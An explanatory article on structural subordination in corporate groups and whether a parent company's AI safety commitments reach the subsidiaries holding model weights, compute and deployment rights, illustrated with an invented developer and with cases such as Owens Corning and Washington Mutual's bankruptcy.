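# Structural subordination and AI safety: whether a parent company's commitments reach the subsidiaries that hold model weights and compute

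## What are a holding company, a subsidiary and a safety commitment?

A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies. The companies it controls are its subsidiaries. A subsidiary that owns the business's property, employs its staff or signs its contracts is an operating subsidiary. The company at the top is the parent. It can be a nonprofit, and it may control the others through special voting rights without owning most of the shares. The AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind both belong to groups made up of a parent and its subsidiaries.

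Structural subordination is a lending term for the weak position of someone who lends to a parent company when a subsidiary owns the valuable property, because the subsidiary's own creditors are paid out of that property first. *Structural subordination*, an entry in the Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki, attributes the problem partly to holding a claim against the "wrong" legal entity.

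Something similar may happen with safety. Many AI developers have a safety body, meaning a board, committee or trust whose job is to put safety or a public mission ahead of profit. That body may belong to the parent company, while companies below it hold the model, the chips and the customer contracts. Whether the parent's promises apply to the company that holds the model depends on ordinary corporate law.

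### The Larkmoor group

Larkmoor is an invented AI developer made up of three companies.

| Company | What it has | Whom it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor Holdings (the parent) | All the shares in the other two companies; a safety board of five outside experts | Bondholders |
| Larkmoor Models | The AI model, the research staff, the right to sell access | Staff, suppliers, customers |
| Larkmoor Compute | A five-year rental contract for data-centre capacity | A cloud provider and a bank |

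Holdings has published a policy: no Larkmoor model goes to the public until the safety board approves it.

A share in Larkmoor Models gives its holder a vote on its directors, part of any profit they decide to pay out, and part of whatever remains after its creditors are paid if the company closes. Creditors are the people and organizations a company owes, such as a bank, a landlord or an engineer waiting for last month's salary. Directors run the company or supervise the executives who do. Holdings picks the directors of Models and can replace them, but while they serve, their decisions count as those of Models.

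A company that cannot pay its debts is insolvent. Usually, a court or an official then collects its assets and uses them to pay its creditors, then its shareholders if anything is left. Each company in a group goes through this separately. If Compute missed its rent, the cloud provider would have a claim against Compute, and Models could in principle keep operating, though it would need to find chips elsewhere.

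All this rests on corporate separateness, the rule that each company in a group has its own assets, debts and promises. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) shows how literally American courts apply it. Farm workers from four Latin American countries had sued over a pesticide, and two Israeli chemical companies drawn into the case wanted the procedural privileges of a foreign state's "instrumentality". In the mid-1980s Israel owned a company that owned most of a second company. The second company owned most of one of the two chemical companies, which owned most of the other. The Court held that this indirect ownership was not enough to qualify. A parent does not own a subsidiary's assets merely because it owns the subsidiary's shares, and even more clearly does not own the companies further down. The two companies also argued that Israel had controlled them in practice,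 but the Court answered that control and ownership are distinct concepts. Courts rarely disregard the boundary between a company and its shareholders ("piercing the corporate veil"), and do so only for fraud or something comparably exceptional.

So Larkmoor Holdings does not own the Larkmoor model, even though it owns every share in the company that does.

An older Delaware case shows what this means for a parent's creditors. Werner Buechner, a former employee of the German company Bayer, sued it for breach of his employment contract and tried to seize its half of an American chemical business. Bayer had sold that stake to its Canadian subsidiary four months before the suit. In *Buechner v. Farbenfabriken Bayer Aktiengesellschaft* (1959), the Supreme Court of Delaware assumed that Bayer owned all of the Canadian company but still ruled against Buechner, because a parent's creditor cannot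 claim a subsidiary's property unless there was fraud. The lower court, in *Buechner v. Farbenfabriken Bayer Aktiengesell*, had reasoned that the Canadian company had its own creditors, who could count on its assets not going to pay the parent's debts.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, in *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), call this protection "entity shielding". It protects the company's property from the owners' creditors, while limited liability, the better-known half of corporate separateness, protects the owners' property from the company's creditors. They think entity shielding matters more, both economically and historically. The sale in Buechner's case is the awkward detail for AI safety, because a parent can move an asset into a subsidiary, and obligations that bind only the parent do not automatically follow it.

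### Weights, compute and deployment rights

Larkmoor Models owns a file containing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling the weights mostly means keeping them secret, and that control is easily lost. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stress that nobody can recall weights after a public release. Hosting sites can take the file down, but copies survive elsewhere, so a safety board can achieve very little by persuading the company to withdraw a model even a day after its release.

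Compute, the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run, works in nearly the opposite way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that an AI supercomputer has tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts, which makes it hard to hide, and that its owner can shut users out. A company can therefore use its control over compute repeatedly and at short notice. Larkmoor Compute only rents, so its cloud provider can also cut off access. Some researchers want governments to make use of that power. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, describes proposals for cloud providers to check customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules. It also reports the standard objection that once weights are public, people can run the model in too many places for a few cloud companies to matter.

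Compute may be becoming more important relative to weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs level off while models do far more computation each time someone uses them. A thief who stole the weights would then still have to pay for the computation to run the model, which would be most of the total cost.

Deployment rights are the legal rights to offer a model to users. They can come from owning the model or from a licence, and a licence can give them to a company outside the group. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, from April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. If Larkmoor Models had granted a similar licence and handed over a copy of the weights, the safety board could not take the model off the market just by changing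 its mind. Whether the licensee had to stop offering the model would depend on the wording of the licence.

In the invented group, Compute could switch the model off immediately but could not stop Models from taking its file to another cloud. Models could withhold the file but could not serve customers without chips.

### Claim, power and duty

It is vague to say that a parent "has rights over" its subsidiary. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained about that sort of vagueness a century ago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* recounts, he distinguished four legal positions that are all called rights: claim, privilege, power and immunity. Two of these, along with the concept of a duty, are the most useful for describing corporate groups, and it helps to give them slightly narrower meanings than Hohfeld's.

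- A **claim** on a subsidiary's assets is a right to payment out of what the subsidiary owns.
- The **power** to direct a subsidiary is the ability to decide what it does, usually by choosing its directors.
- A **duty** of the subsidiary is an obligation in the subsidiary's own name, which binds it whoever owns its shares.

As things stand, Holdings has full power over Models but can claim only what is left after Models' creditors are paid. Models has no safety duty, because the published policy is Holdings' policy.

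A claim, power and a duty can each exist without the others. Suppose Holdings sells its ordinary shares in Models to investors and keeps one special share that elects the directors and pays nothing. Holdings could still dismiss the whole board, but it would receive no money if Models closed. If Holdings instead lends Compute $200 million and then sells all its shares in Compute, it has a better claim than any shareholder but no vote. Or Models might sign a contract with a government laboratory, promising to submit each new model for testing before release. If Holdings then sells Models to a competitor, Holdings has neither a claim nor power, but Models is still bound by the contract under its new owner.

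The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the OpenAI business, which measures its claim on the business's value. Control is set separately. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the foundation's board alone appoints the business's directors for as long as the foundation keeps a special class of stock. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, mixed up the claim with control when he wrote in 2026 that the 26% stake means the board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Investors who supply the money may well have influence too, but the percentage does not measure it.

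A parent's power over a subsidiary also tends to take effect more slowly than a duty on the subsidiary itself. Larkmoor's safety board has no vote in Models. It has to persuade the directors of Holdings, who then have to press the directors of Models to give the order or replace them with directors who will. If anyone in that chain hesitates for a day, the weights may already be public. A duty on Models would apply before the release, to the people handling the file, although someone with standing would still have to be willing to enforce it.

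### Four forms of safety commitment

The most common form of safety commitment is a published policy. Large developers publish frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A policy like this has no second party, and it can be unclear which company has made the commitment. *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the framework dates from April 2025 and does not reflect that there are now two OpenAI entities, with the safety committee in the upper one. On its face, a policy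 binds nobody unless a statute penalizes breaking it, as California's now does for some frameworks.

A charter clause is firmer because the charter, or certificate of incorporation, is a company's founding document and binds the company and its directors. The best-known such clause makes the company a public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

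This duty is loose, because the same subchapter provides that directors owe nothing to the people who stand to benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling on these duties, from July 2026. Stockholders had challenged a financing that would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the case under a rule that protects any decision by informed, disinterested directors short of outright waste. PBC status seems to let directors hold back a profitable model while doing little to require it.

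A charter can go further by limiting what directors may consider. The California memorandum describes a clause in the charter of OpenAI's business that requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Such a clause binds only the directors of the company whose charter contains it. If Larkmoor Holdings adopted one and Models did not, the directors of Models could still consider revenue when deciding those issues.

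A contract binds whoever signs it. The same memorandum provides for a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its business that gives the safety committee an effective right of approval over the business's safety decisions. If Holdings and Models signed something similar, Models would have a duty of its own, but Compute would not, because it had not signed. Within a corporate group, the parent is often the only party that can enforce such a promise, and it can usually agree to weaken it.

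Last, a company can give an undertaking, or formal promise, to a regulator. The California memorandum is an example. Its only parties are the Attorney General and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit parent. It contains many statements about what the business will do, such as publishing a yearly report on its mission, but it also provides that its terms apply only to the parties. The lawyer who signed for OpenAI works for a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc." The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions from a second regulator, among them that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, stay off the business's board. An undertaking of this kind can oblige a parent to use its power over a subsidiary, but it doesn't make the subsidiary a party to the promise.

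Structural subordination concerns creditors' claims. A lender to Larkmoor Holdings worries about what Models owns and who gets paid from it. The safety board wants Models to hold back a release, and for that it relies on Holdings' power or on a duty that Models has taken on. This weakens the comparison, because the shares that put Holdings last in line for payment also let it choose Models' directors. But the bondholders and the members of the public who trust the safety policy are alike in one respect, because both have a promise from a company that does not have what they care about.

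## Why are a holding company's creditors paid after its subsidiaries' creditors?

Structural subordination follows from two ordinary rules of company law and requires no separate statute. Each company is liable only for its own debts, and a company's creditors are paid before its shareholders.

Suppose Larkmoor Models becomes insolvent. Its engineers, suppliers and customers file claims against it. The bondholders of Larkmoor Holdings cannot, because Models never borrowed from them. Like Buechner, who could not reach the Canadian company through Bayer, they have a claim on the parent alone. Holdings takes part only as Models' shareholder, so it receives whatever is left after Models' creditors are paid. The bondholders then collect from Holdings. Even if they are Holdings' most senior creditors, Models' assets reach them only after Models' own creditors have been paid, including a caterer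 with an outstanding bill.

American lawyers call the ranking of creditors above shareholders the absolute priority rule. Courts enforce it even when a company has plenty of money, unless creditors agree to waive it. The car-rental company Hertz filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, recovered quickly, and distributed about $1.1 billion in value to its stockholders. It repaid its noteholders' principal but offered them less interest than their contracts promised. The law firm Nelson Mullins' review of the case, *HERTZ After Cert Denial* (2026), describes how the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, made Hertz pay the noteholders more than $250 million extra. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026.

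The ranking determines who bears the loss if there isn't enough money to pay everyone, but it doesn't set payment dates. While Models is financially healthy, it can pay dividends, and Holdings can use them to pay its bondholders years before Models' own long-term debts fall due.

### Agreed rankings and secured loans

Creditors can also agree to rank low. *Debt Subordination in Corporate Liquidation* (Lehtimäki, 2007) describes two ways to do this under English law. A creditor can agree with the borrower to collect only after other creditors have been paid, or it can promise to hand over whatever it receives to a senior creditor until that creditor has been paid in full. In both cases the creditors have lent to the same company and the junior one has consented. Structural subordination instead arises between creditors of different companies, and the junior creditor need not consent to it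 and may not even know how much the subsidiary owes.

Some borrowers create structural subordination deliberately. Lehtimäki explains that in a debt-financed takeover, the holding company often issues the riskier bonds, while the acquiring company or the business it is buying takes out the senior loan. The holding company then depends on payments the business can lawfully make to it, such as dividends. Its bondholders accept this in return for a higher interest rate.

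A secured lender has first call on particular property, such as a building or a rack of chips, if the borrower defaults. But a borrower can only offer property that it owns. If Holdings gave its bondholders security over all its shares in Models and then defaulted, they could seize the shares and become Models' shareholders. The caterer, which has no security, would still be paid before them.

### The formula

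Let P be the value of the parent's own assets, leaving out its stake in the subsidiary. Let A be the subsidiary's assets, D the subsidiary's debts and L the parent's debts. The parent's creditors together recover:

**the lesser of L and P + max(0, A − D)**

The expression max(0, A − D) is the value of the parent's shares. Limited liability keeps it from falling below zero.

Suppose Holdings has $5 million in cash and owes its bondholders $40 million, while Models owes $80 million. The example excludes Larkmoor Compute and bankruptcy costs, which can be large.

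| Models' assets ($ million) | Models' creditors recover | Holdings receives ($ million) | Holdings' bondholders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 100% | 35 | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 20 | 62.5% |
| 85 | 100% | 5 | 25% |
| 80 | 100% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 75% | 0 | 12.5% |

When Models' assets fall from $100 million to $85 million, the bondholders lose $15 million and Models' creditors lose nothing. The bondholders bear every dollar of lost value between $115 million and $80 million, and Models' creditors bear any further loss below $80 million. The bondholders always keep the $5 million in Holdings, which Models' creditors cannot reach.

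A parent with several subsidiaries receives the sum of max(0, A − D), calculated separately for each one. If Compute's debts exceeded its assets by $30 million, the shortfall would not reduce what Holdings receives from Models, unless Models had promised to cover Compute's debts.

Lenders know this, so according to the ACT Wiki they usually lend to a group company with substantial assets, or to a holding company if other lenders' claims on the subsidiaries' assets come to less than 15% of the group's debt.

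### Guarantees from the subsidiary

A lender to the parent can avoid this problem by having the subsidiary guarantee the loan, which means promising to pay if the parent does not. The subsidiary then owes the lender directly.

Suppose Models has guaranteed Holdings' bonds and has assets of $85 million. It owes $80 million to its own creditors and $40 million to the bondholders, for a total of $120 million. If no creditor has security, each receives 85/120 of its claim, or 70.8%. The bondholders get $28.3 million from Models and the $5 million in Holdings, for a total of $33.3 million. That is 83.3% of what they are owed, compared with 25% without the guarantee. This calculation assumes that Models cannot ask Holdings for its money back until the bondholders have been paid in full.

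Models' other creditors are paid 70.8% of what they are owed, instead of all of it. They lose $23.3 million, the amount the bondholders gain. The bondholders do better than the creditors who dealt with Models directly, because the bondholders can claim against two companies.

### Loans from the parent

Holdings could get a similar result by lending the bond money to Models instead of using it to buy shares. Holdings would then be a creditor of Models for $40 million as well as its shareholder. With assets of $85 million, Models would again pay all its creditors 70.8% of what they were owed, and the bondholders would again recover 83.3%. But the loan repayment would go to Holdings and so benefit all of its creditors, whereas a guarantee helps only the lender who asked for it.

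A loan from a controlling shareholder invites suspicion because the same people may act for both the lender and the borrower. American courts can recharacterise such a loan as an investment in shares, whatever the documents call it. In the Larkmoor example, that would put the bondholders back at 25%.

Kirkland & Ellis' *Bankruptcy Court Determines Proper Corporate Governance Necessary to Avoid Recharacterization* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling of this kind from August 2026. In September 2008 the U.S. government lent the insurer AIG $85 billion. AIG immediately sent money through another company to its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which was winding down a huge derivatives business. Nobody documented this as a loan until two years later, when AIG dictated the terms. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022. It proposed to give AIG all of its shares in exchange for the loan, and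 to pay $1 million to former executives to whom it had promised retention pay.

The court treated the loan as equity, noting that it had no repayment schedule, fixed maturity date or security, that the subsidiary's board had never approved it, and that nobody seemed to expect repayment. The court also held that, even as a debt, the loan should rank behind the executives' claims, because AIG employees had misled the executives for years about whether they would be paid. Lawyers call this second remedy equitable subordination.

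AIG's control of the subsidiary counted against it here. In 2008 it had replaced the only independent director with its own executives, and the subsidiary had no independent directors again until January 2022, so there was hardly anyone to bargain over the loan on the subsidiary's behalf. A parent has a better chance of ranking as a creditor if the subsidiary's board can refuse its terms.

Countries differ in how they rank shareholders' loans to an insolvent company. Kokorin (2023), in *Intra-group financing and enterprise group insolvency*, lists Germany, Italy, Spain and Brazil among those whose statutes may rank these loans lower, while Britain and the Netherlands have no general doctrine of this kind. One reason to rank them lower is that shareholders can see trouble coming before outside lenders do, and can move assets out of the company in time. The main objection is that a parent that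 expects to rank last may refuse to lend to a struggling subsidiary, even when a quick loan would save it.

### Substantive consolidation

A bankruptcy court can occasionally remove this ranking through substantive consolidation. Vron's *Owens Corning* explains that the court then treats separate companies as if they had merged. It pools their assets and debts and cancels the guarantees and loans between them. This differs from piercing the corporate veil, which makes a shareholder answer for a company's debts.

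If a court consolidated Holdings and Models when Models had $85 million, there would be $90 million for $120 million of claims, and everyone would recover 75%. Whether the bondholders would welcome that depends on what they had before:

| Treatment when Models has $85 million | Holdings' bondholders | Models' other creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 25% | 100% |
| Models guarantees the bonds | 83.3% | 70.8% |
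| Holdings lent the bond money to Models | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Consolidation | 75% | 75% |

The leading American case on this question involved Owens Corning, a building-materials company facing growing asbestos liability. In 1997 it wanted to borrow $2 billion to buy another company. Its credit was poor, so the banks would lend only with guarantees from its larger American subsidiaries. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2005) wrote that these guarantees gave the banks "structural seniority" over the parent's bondholders and the asbestos claimants. After Owens Corning and 17 subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2000, the group and some of its other creditors proposed a "deemed" consolidation. The companies would stay separate, but the plan would pay creditors as if the companies had merged and would eliminate the banks' guarantees.

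A district judge approved consolidation in 2004, partly because it would simplify the case. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in *In re Owens Corning* (2005), calling the proposal a "ploy" to take one group's rights and give other creditors a windfall. Without the creditors' consent, the court would allow consolidation only if the companies had ignored their separateness before bankruptcy so badly that creditors dealt with them as one, or if their affairs were so tangled afterwards that separating them would hurt every creditor. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Third Circuit Restricts Substantive Consolidation in Owens Corning*, the court thought consolidation would require nearly a "perfect storm".

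One of Owens Corning's subsidiaries looks much like Larkmoor Models. Owens Corning had assigned its American intellectual property, worth more than $500 million, to this subsidiary, which licensed it back for royalties. The subsidiary had its own staff, bank accounts and research plant. The Third Circuit observed that the arrangement shielded the property from liability, and it treated the group's record-keeping and formalities as evidence that the companies were really separate. An AI developer that kept its weights in a company run this carefully could probably expect the same treatment.

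Before that ruling, the outcome was harder to predict. McClellan's undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Creditor Interactions in Complex Bankruptcies* (2006), looks at the retailer Kmart, which went bankrupt in 2002. Lenders with claims of more than $1 billion had guarantees from Kmart's subsidiaries, which owed almost nothing to anyone else. Suppliers and landlords mostly had claims against the parent alone, and argued for consolidation because they had dealt with Kmart as a single business. The two sides settled, and the lenders took less than strict separateness might have given them, while the suppliers and landlords got somewhat more.

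McClellan's model shows why that was a sensible bargain. Suppose the parent has assets of 60, the subsidiary has 40, and the lenders and the suppliers are each owed 100. If the companies stay separate, the lenders take the subsidiary's 40, then share the parent's 60 with the suppliers in proportion to their remaining claims of 60 and 100. The suppliers get 37.5. Under consolidation they would get 50. If everyone thinks a judge is 80% likely to keep the companies separate, the suppliers can expect 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 from going to court. The lenders might offer that much, or a little more to avoid legal costs. In the states where *Owens Corning* applies, the suppliers' threat would now be weaker.

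### Energy Future Holdings and the cost of waiting

A bankruptcy can last for years, and the parent's creditors can recover much less if the subsidiary's debts keep accruing interest in the meantime. Suppose Models has $100 million and owes $80 million at 10% simple interest. After two years its debt D is $96 million, and Holdings' bondholders recover 22.5%, compared with 62.5% if interest stops on the day of filing.

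When Energy Future Holdings, a Texas electricity group, went bankrupt, an intermediate holding company in the group owed about $1.57 billion in principal on notes paying at least 11.25%. The noteholders wanted interest at the contract rate for the time spent in bankruptcy before any value went up to the parent. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *In re Energy Future Holdings Corp* (2015) held that they had no automatic right to it. The court could award interest at a rate it thought appropriate if fairness required, but it doubted that fairness required it here. The subsidiary's shareholder was another bankrupt company in an "integrated capital structure", so the interest would reduce what the group's other creditors recovered, and the ultimate owners were getting nothing anyway.

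Law360's *Structural Subordination May No Longer Have Your Back* (2015) argued that the ruling cast doubt on whether creditors could rely on a subsidiary's separateness. This seems overstated. The noteholders still ranked ahead of the parent for their principal and for interest up to the filing, and the court did not pool the two companies' assets. But the court did consider who stood behind the shareholder, which would be irrelevant if the companies were treated as strictly separate.

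The Hertz decision has since strengthened the position of creditors whose company turns out to be solvent, but it doesn't settle the Energy Future question. Nelson Mullins stresses that courts still set the interest rate case by case, and that Hertz's stockholders had already received $1.1 billion. A court might be more sympathetic to a parent whose own creditors were still waiting to be paid.

### Who gives the orders

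Shareholders control a solvent subsidiary even though they rank behind its creditors. If Models has assets of $81 million and debts of $80 million, Holdings' shares are worth only $1 million, but Holdings still elects every director. Kokorin notes that shareholders keep the power to appoint and remove directors outside insolvency proceedings, and sometimes during them. Holdings could use that power to have Models delay a release on its safety board's advice, and Models' creditors could not object merely because they rank first.

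Creditors who want influence over a subsidiary's conduct have to bargain for it, as Owens Corning's banks did in their 1997 loan agreement. The subsidiaries promised to keep separate books and remain separate companies. The agreement also restricted mergers and loss-making deals with the parent, and it let the banks visit each subsidiary and question its managers.

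## What happened to Washington Mutual's parent company when its bank was seized?

Washington Mutual, a banking group based in Seattle, failed in September 2008. Its parent company lost the bank in one day, and the parties then spent more than three years fighting over the remaining money. The case tests both the ranking of creditors and a shareholder's power to give orders.

The parent, Washington Mutual, Inc., was a holding company that owned Washington Mutual Bank, the largest savings and loan association in the United States, with over 2,200 branches and $188.3 billion in deposits. Each company had its own bondholders.

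### The run, the seizure and the sale

*In re Washington Mutual, Inc.*, a January 2011 opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, describes how the bank failed. Its revenue and earnings began falling in 2007. By September 2008, rating agencies had sharply downgraded the bank and its parent. Customers withdrew more than $16 billion in the ten days from 15 September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The withdrawals were less than a tenth of the bank's deposits, but a bank lends out most of its money and cannot recall those loans in a week.

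On 25 September the Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's regulator, seized the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. A receiver takes over a failed bank's property and uses it to pay the bank's creditors. The FDIC sold nearly all of the bank to JPMorgan Chase the same day. JPMorgan paid $1.88 billion and took on more than $145 billion of deposits and other liabilities. The parent company filed for bankruptcy on 26 September.

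The parent's board had no say in any of this. Federal law gives the receiver of a failed bank the powers of its directors and shareholders, so the FDIC, as receiver, did not need a vote from either group. The *Post-Confirmation Quarterly Summary Report* (2019) of the WMI Liquidating Trust, which took over the parent's remaining affairs, says that the regulator told the parent the receiver was taking immediate possession of the bank's assets.

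After the seizure, the parent company could only seek money. It filed claims with the FDIC in December 2008, and the FDIC denied all of them in January 2009. In March, the parent sued on five counts, none of which sought the return of the bank. It alleged, among other things, that the FDIC had squandered the bank's assets and had taken the parent's shares without just compensation.

The FDIC's *Information for Claimants in Washington Mutual Bank* (2008), issued four days after the seizure, explains that JPMorgan acquired the bank's secured debt but not the claims of unsecured bondholders, who would have to apply to the receiver. The notice also states that nobody outside the group owned stock in the bank. People who thought they did owned shares in the parent, which was not part of the receivership.

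The receiver kept the bank's legal claims against other people. It sued three former officers, including the chief executive, for more than $900 million and settled with former executives for roughly $64 million, according to American Banker's *FDIC Close to Finalizing $64 Million Settlement with Wamu Execs*.

### The fight over what the parent owned

Courthouse News reported that the parent's bankruptcy filing listed $32.9 billion in assets and $8.2 billion in debts. The asset figure proved far too high, and other parties claimed much of the assets the parent did have. The FDIC says that it, JPMorgan and the parent had competing claims to more than $20 billion in property.

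The parent had about $3.8 billion on deposit within its own banking group. JPMorgan argued that it had bought this money along with the bank. The parent sued as a depositor to recover it. The FDIC then asked for permission to have JPMorgan return the accounts to the FDIC, which wanted to set them off against what it said the parent owed the receivership.

Tax refunds were worth even more, between $5.5 billion and $5.8 billion. The group filed a single federal tax return, so a refund could go to the parent even if the bank's losses had produced it. Both the parent and JPMorgan claimed the refunds.

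A third dispute involved about $4 billion of trust preferred securities, which pay a fixed return, somewhat like bonds. The investors said they still owned the securities. The court ruled that their interests had already been converted into preferred stock of the parent, and the securities went to JPMorgan. The preferred stock ranked below all of the parent's debt, so the investors now depended on whatever the bankrupt company had left after paying its creditors.

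There were smaller disputes over Visa shares, intellectual property, employee benefit plans and old lawsuits against the government. The parent also tried to recover capital it had put into the bank before the failure.

### The settlement and the two refusals

The main parties announced a settlement in March 2010, and the FDIC's board approved a revised version in May. The parent kept its deposit and shared the tax refunds with JPMorgan, which got the trust preferred securities. JPMorgan and the FDIC dropped claims that the parent estimated at about $27 billion each. The FDIC says the receivership eventually got $843.9 million. The plan's supporters valued the settlement at $6.1 billion to $6.8 billion for the parent's side. Including about $900 million already in hand, they expected the parent to have roughly $7.5 billion to distribute.

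The parent's shareholders complained that it had settled for just enough to pay its creditors, and they wanted an independent examiner. Judge Mary Walrath refused at first, saying the issues had been "investigated to death", but she agreed in July 2010 after the parent and its creditors would not share their own work. According to the FDIC, the examiner concluded that the settlement was fair.

A bankruptcy plan sets out who gets what, and a judge has to confirm it. In January 2011 Judge Walrath found the settlement reasonable but refused to confirm the plan built around it until the parent corrected several deficiencies. The parent revised the plan, and in September she refused again. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *Second Washington Mutual Plan Confirmation Denial May Have Significant Impact on Claims* (2011) that the second refusal surprised many observers, who thought the changes were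 enough.

The second refusal was mainly about interest. Stevens & Lee's *WaMu Plan Denied Confirmation for Second Time Amidst Insider Trading Allegations* explains that Walrath allowed creditors of a solvent company interest only at the federal judgment rate, which was lower than the rate in their contracts. After three years of bankruptcy, the rate mattered a lot because every extra dollar of interest for one class came from the classes below it. Senior creditors might still make up the difference at the expense of junior creditors who had agreed to rank behind them. The Third Circuit was later more generous to creditors in the Hertz case.

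Walrath also took seriously an allegation of insider trading against four hedge funds that had helped negotiate the settlement and had traded the parent's securities. She held that creditors might be liable for trading when they knew that confidential talks were under way, which gave the shareholders leverage. Bloomberg reported that after mediation the shareholders agreed not to sue the funds in return for ownership of what remained of the parent. The court confirmed a new plan in February 2012, and the first payments went out on 23 March.

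No court decided who owned the deposit or the tax refunds. In her September 2011 opinion, also titled *In re Washington Mutual, Inc*, Walrath stressed that approving a settlement is not a ruling on the underlying claims. A settlement only has to meet "the lowest point in the range of reasonableness". The case is therefore better evidence of what happened to the money than of what the law required.

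### What each group recovered

Federal law sets the order of payment when a bank fails. The receiver's expenses come first, followed by deposits, then general creditors such as senior bondholders, then subordinated debt. Shareholders come last, a group the FDIC describes as "including holding companies and their creditors". The statute therefore imposes structural subordination on banks' parent companies by ranking the parent's creditors behind the bank's own.

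Depositors lost nothing, because JPMorgan took over their accounts. Problem Bank List, a blog about bank failures, noted that the deposit insurance fund had no losses either.

The recovery of the bank's senior bondholders takes some working out. They held about $6.08 billion of claims against the receivership. Trusts that had bought mortgages from the group also had a claim, because they alleged that it had misdescribed the loans. The FDIC's *Settlement Agreement* (2016) gave these trusts a claim of $3.007 billion, ranking equally with the bondholders, and gave JPMorgan $645 million in cash. At the end of 2015 the receivership had assets of $2.756 billion, about $7 million of administrative liabilities and about $19 million of other general claims. In millions of dollars, that implies a recovery of:

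**(2,756 − 7 − 645) ÷ (6,078 + 19 + 3,007) = 2,104 ÷ 9,104 ≈ 23%**

The consulting firm Compass Lexecon worked for the trustee of the mortgage trusts. Its *Deutsche Bank National Trust RMBS Settlement* values the trusts' claim at about $695 million, which also implies a recovery of about 23%. Without the trusts' claim and the payment to JPMorgan, the same assets would have covered about 45% of what the receivership owed.

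The bank's senior bondholders also received a single payment from the parent to settle their claims against it. The WMI Liquidating Trust (2012) reported paying $326.8 million on about $6.1 billion of claims, or 5.4%. This brought their total recovery to around 28%, which could change slightly because the FDIC's *Receivership Financial Statements* still listed the receivership as active in March 2026. The bank's junior bondholders could expect nothing.

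The parent's creditors did far better. When the court first considered the plan, the plan's supporters expected every class to recover in full with interest except the lowest-ranking one, which would get about 74%. In the end, the junior noteholders also recovered everything. They had invested through a trust that bought about $1.19 billion of the parent's debt, which ranked behind all the parent's senior borrowing, according to the plan's disclosure statement on CapEdge. The liquidating trust finished paying their class in February 2019, then turned to a small group of subordinated claims worth $47.2 million with interest. In December 2019, the WMI Liquidating Trust (2019) announced a final payment of $35 million to $40 million, due the following month.

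| Group | Whose creditor or shareholder | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors | The bank | 100% |
| Senior bondholders | The bank | About 28%, including 5% from the parent |
| Junior bondholders | The bank | Probably nothing |
| The parent, for its shares | The bank | Nothing |
| Senior creditors | The parent | 100% |
| Junior noteholders | The parent | 100%, after more than ten years |
| Preferred and common shareholders | The parent | Shares in a small reinsurance company |

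The shareholders' company was an insurance subsidiary that had stopped taking new business. Under the deal Bloomberg described, preferred shareholders would get 70% of the new stock and common shareholders the rest. The company also had past losses that might reduce its future taxes. It later became Mr. Cooper Group.

### Where the assets were

Based only on the rule that a parent's creditors rank behind its subsidiary's, one would have expected the bank's bondholders to recover more than the parent's noteholders. In *Washington Mutual Senior Bondholders Announce That They Do Not Support the Proposed Settlement*, a press release from May 2010, the bondholders' lawyer William Isaacson complained that the parent's noteholders would recover almost everything. He said those noteholders had known when they bought that in a double insolvency "their recovery would be subordinate to that of bank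 creditors".

But the rule, which governs only what the parent gets for its shares, still held, because the parent got nothing for them. In the payment formula given earlier, the shares were worth zero, so the payment depended on P, the parent's own assets. P was about $7.5 billion, against $8.2 billion of debts at the time of filing.

Some of that money had probably come out of the bank while it was still open. In their press release, the bondholders say the parent took nearly $13 billion in dividends from the bank in 2006 and 2007, and later put back only a fraction. They also accuse the parent of withdrawing about $4 billion in deposits during the bank's last week. This is the bondholders' side of a dispute in which they stood to gain billions.

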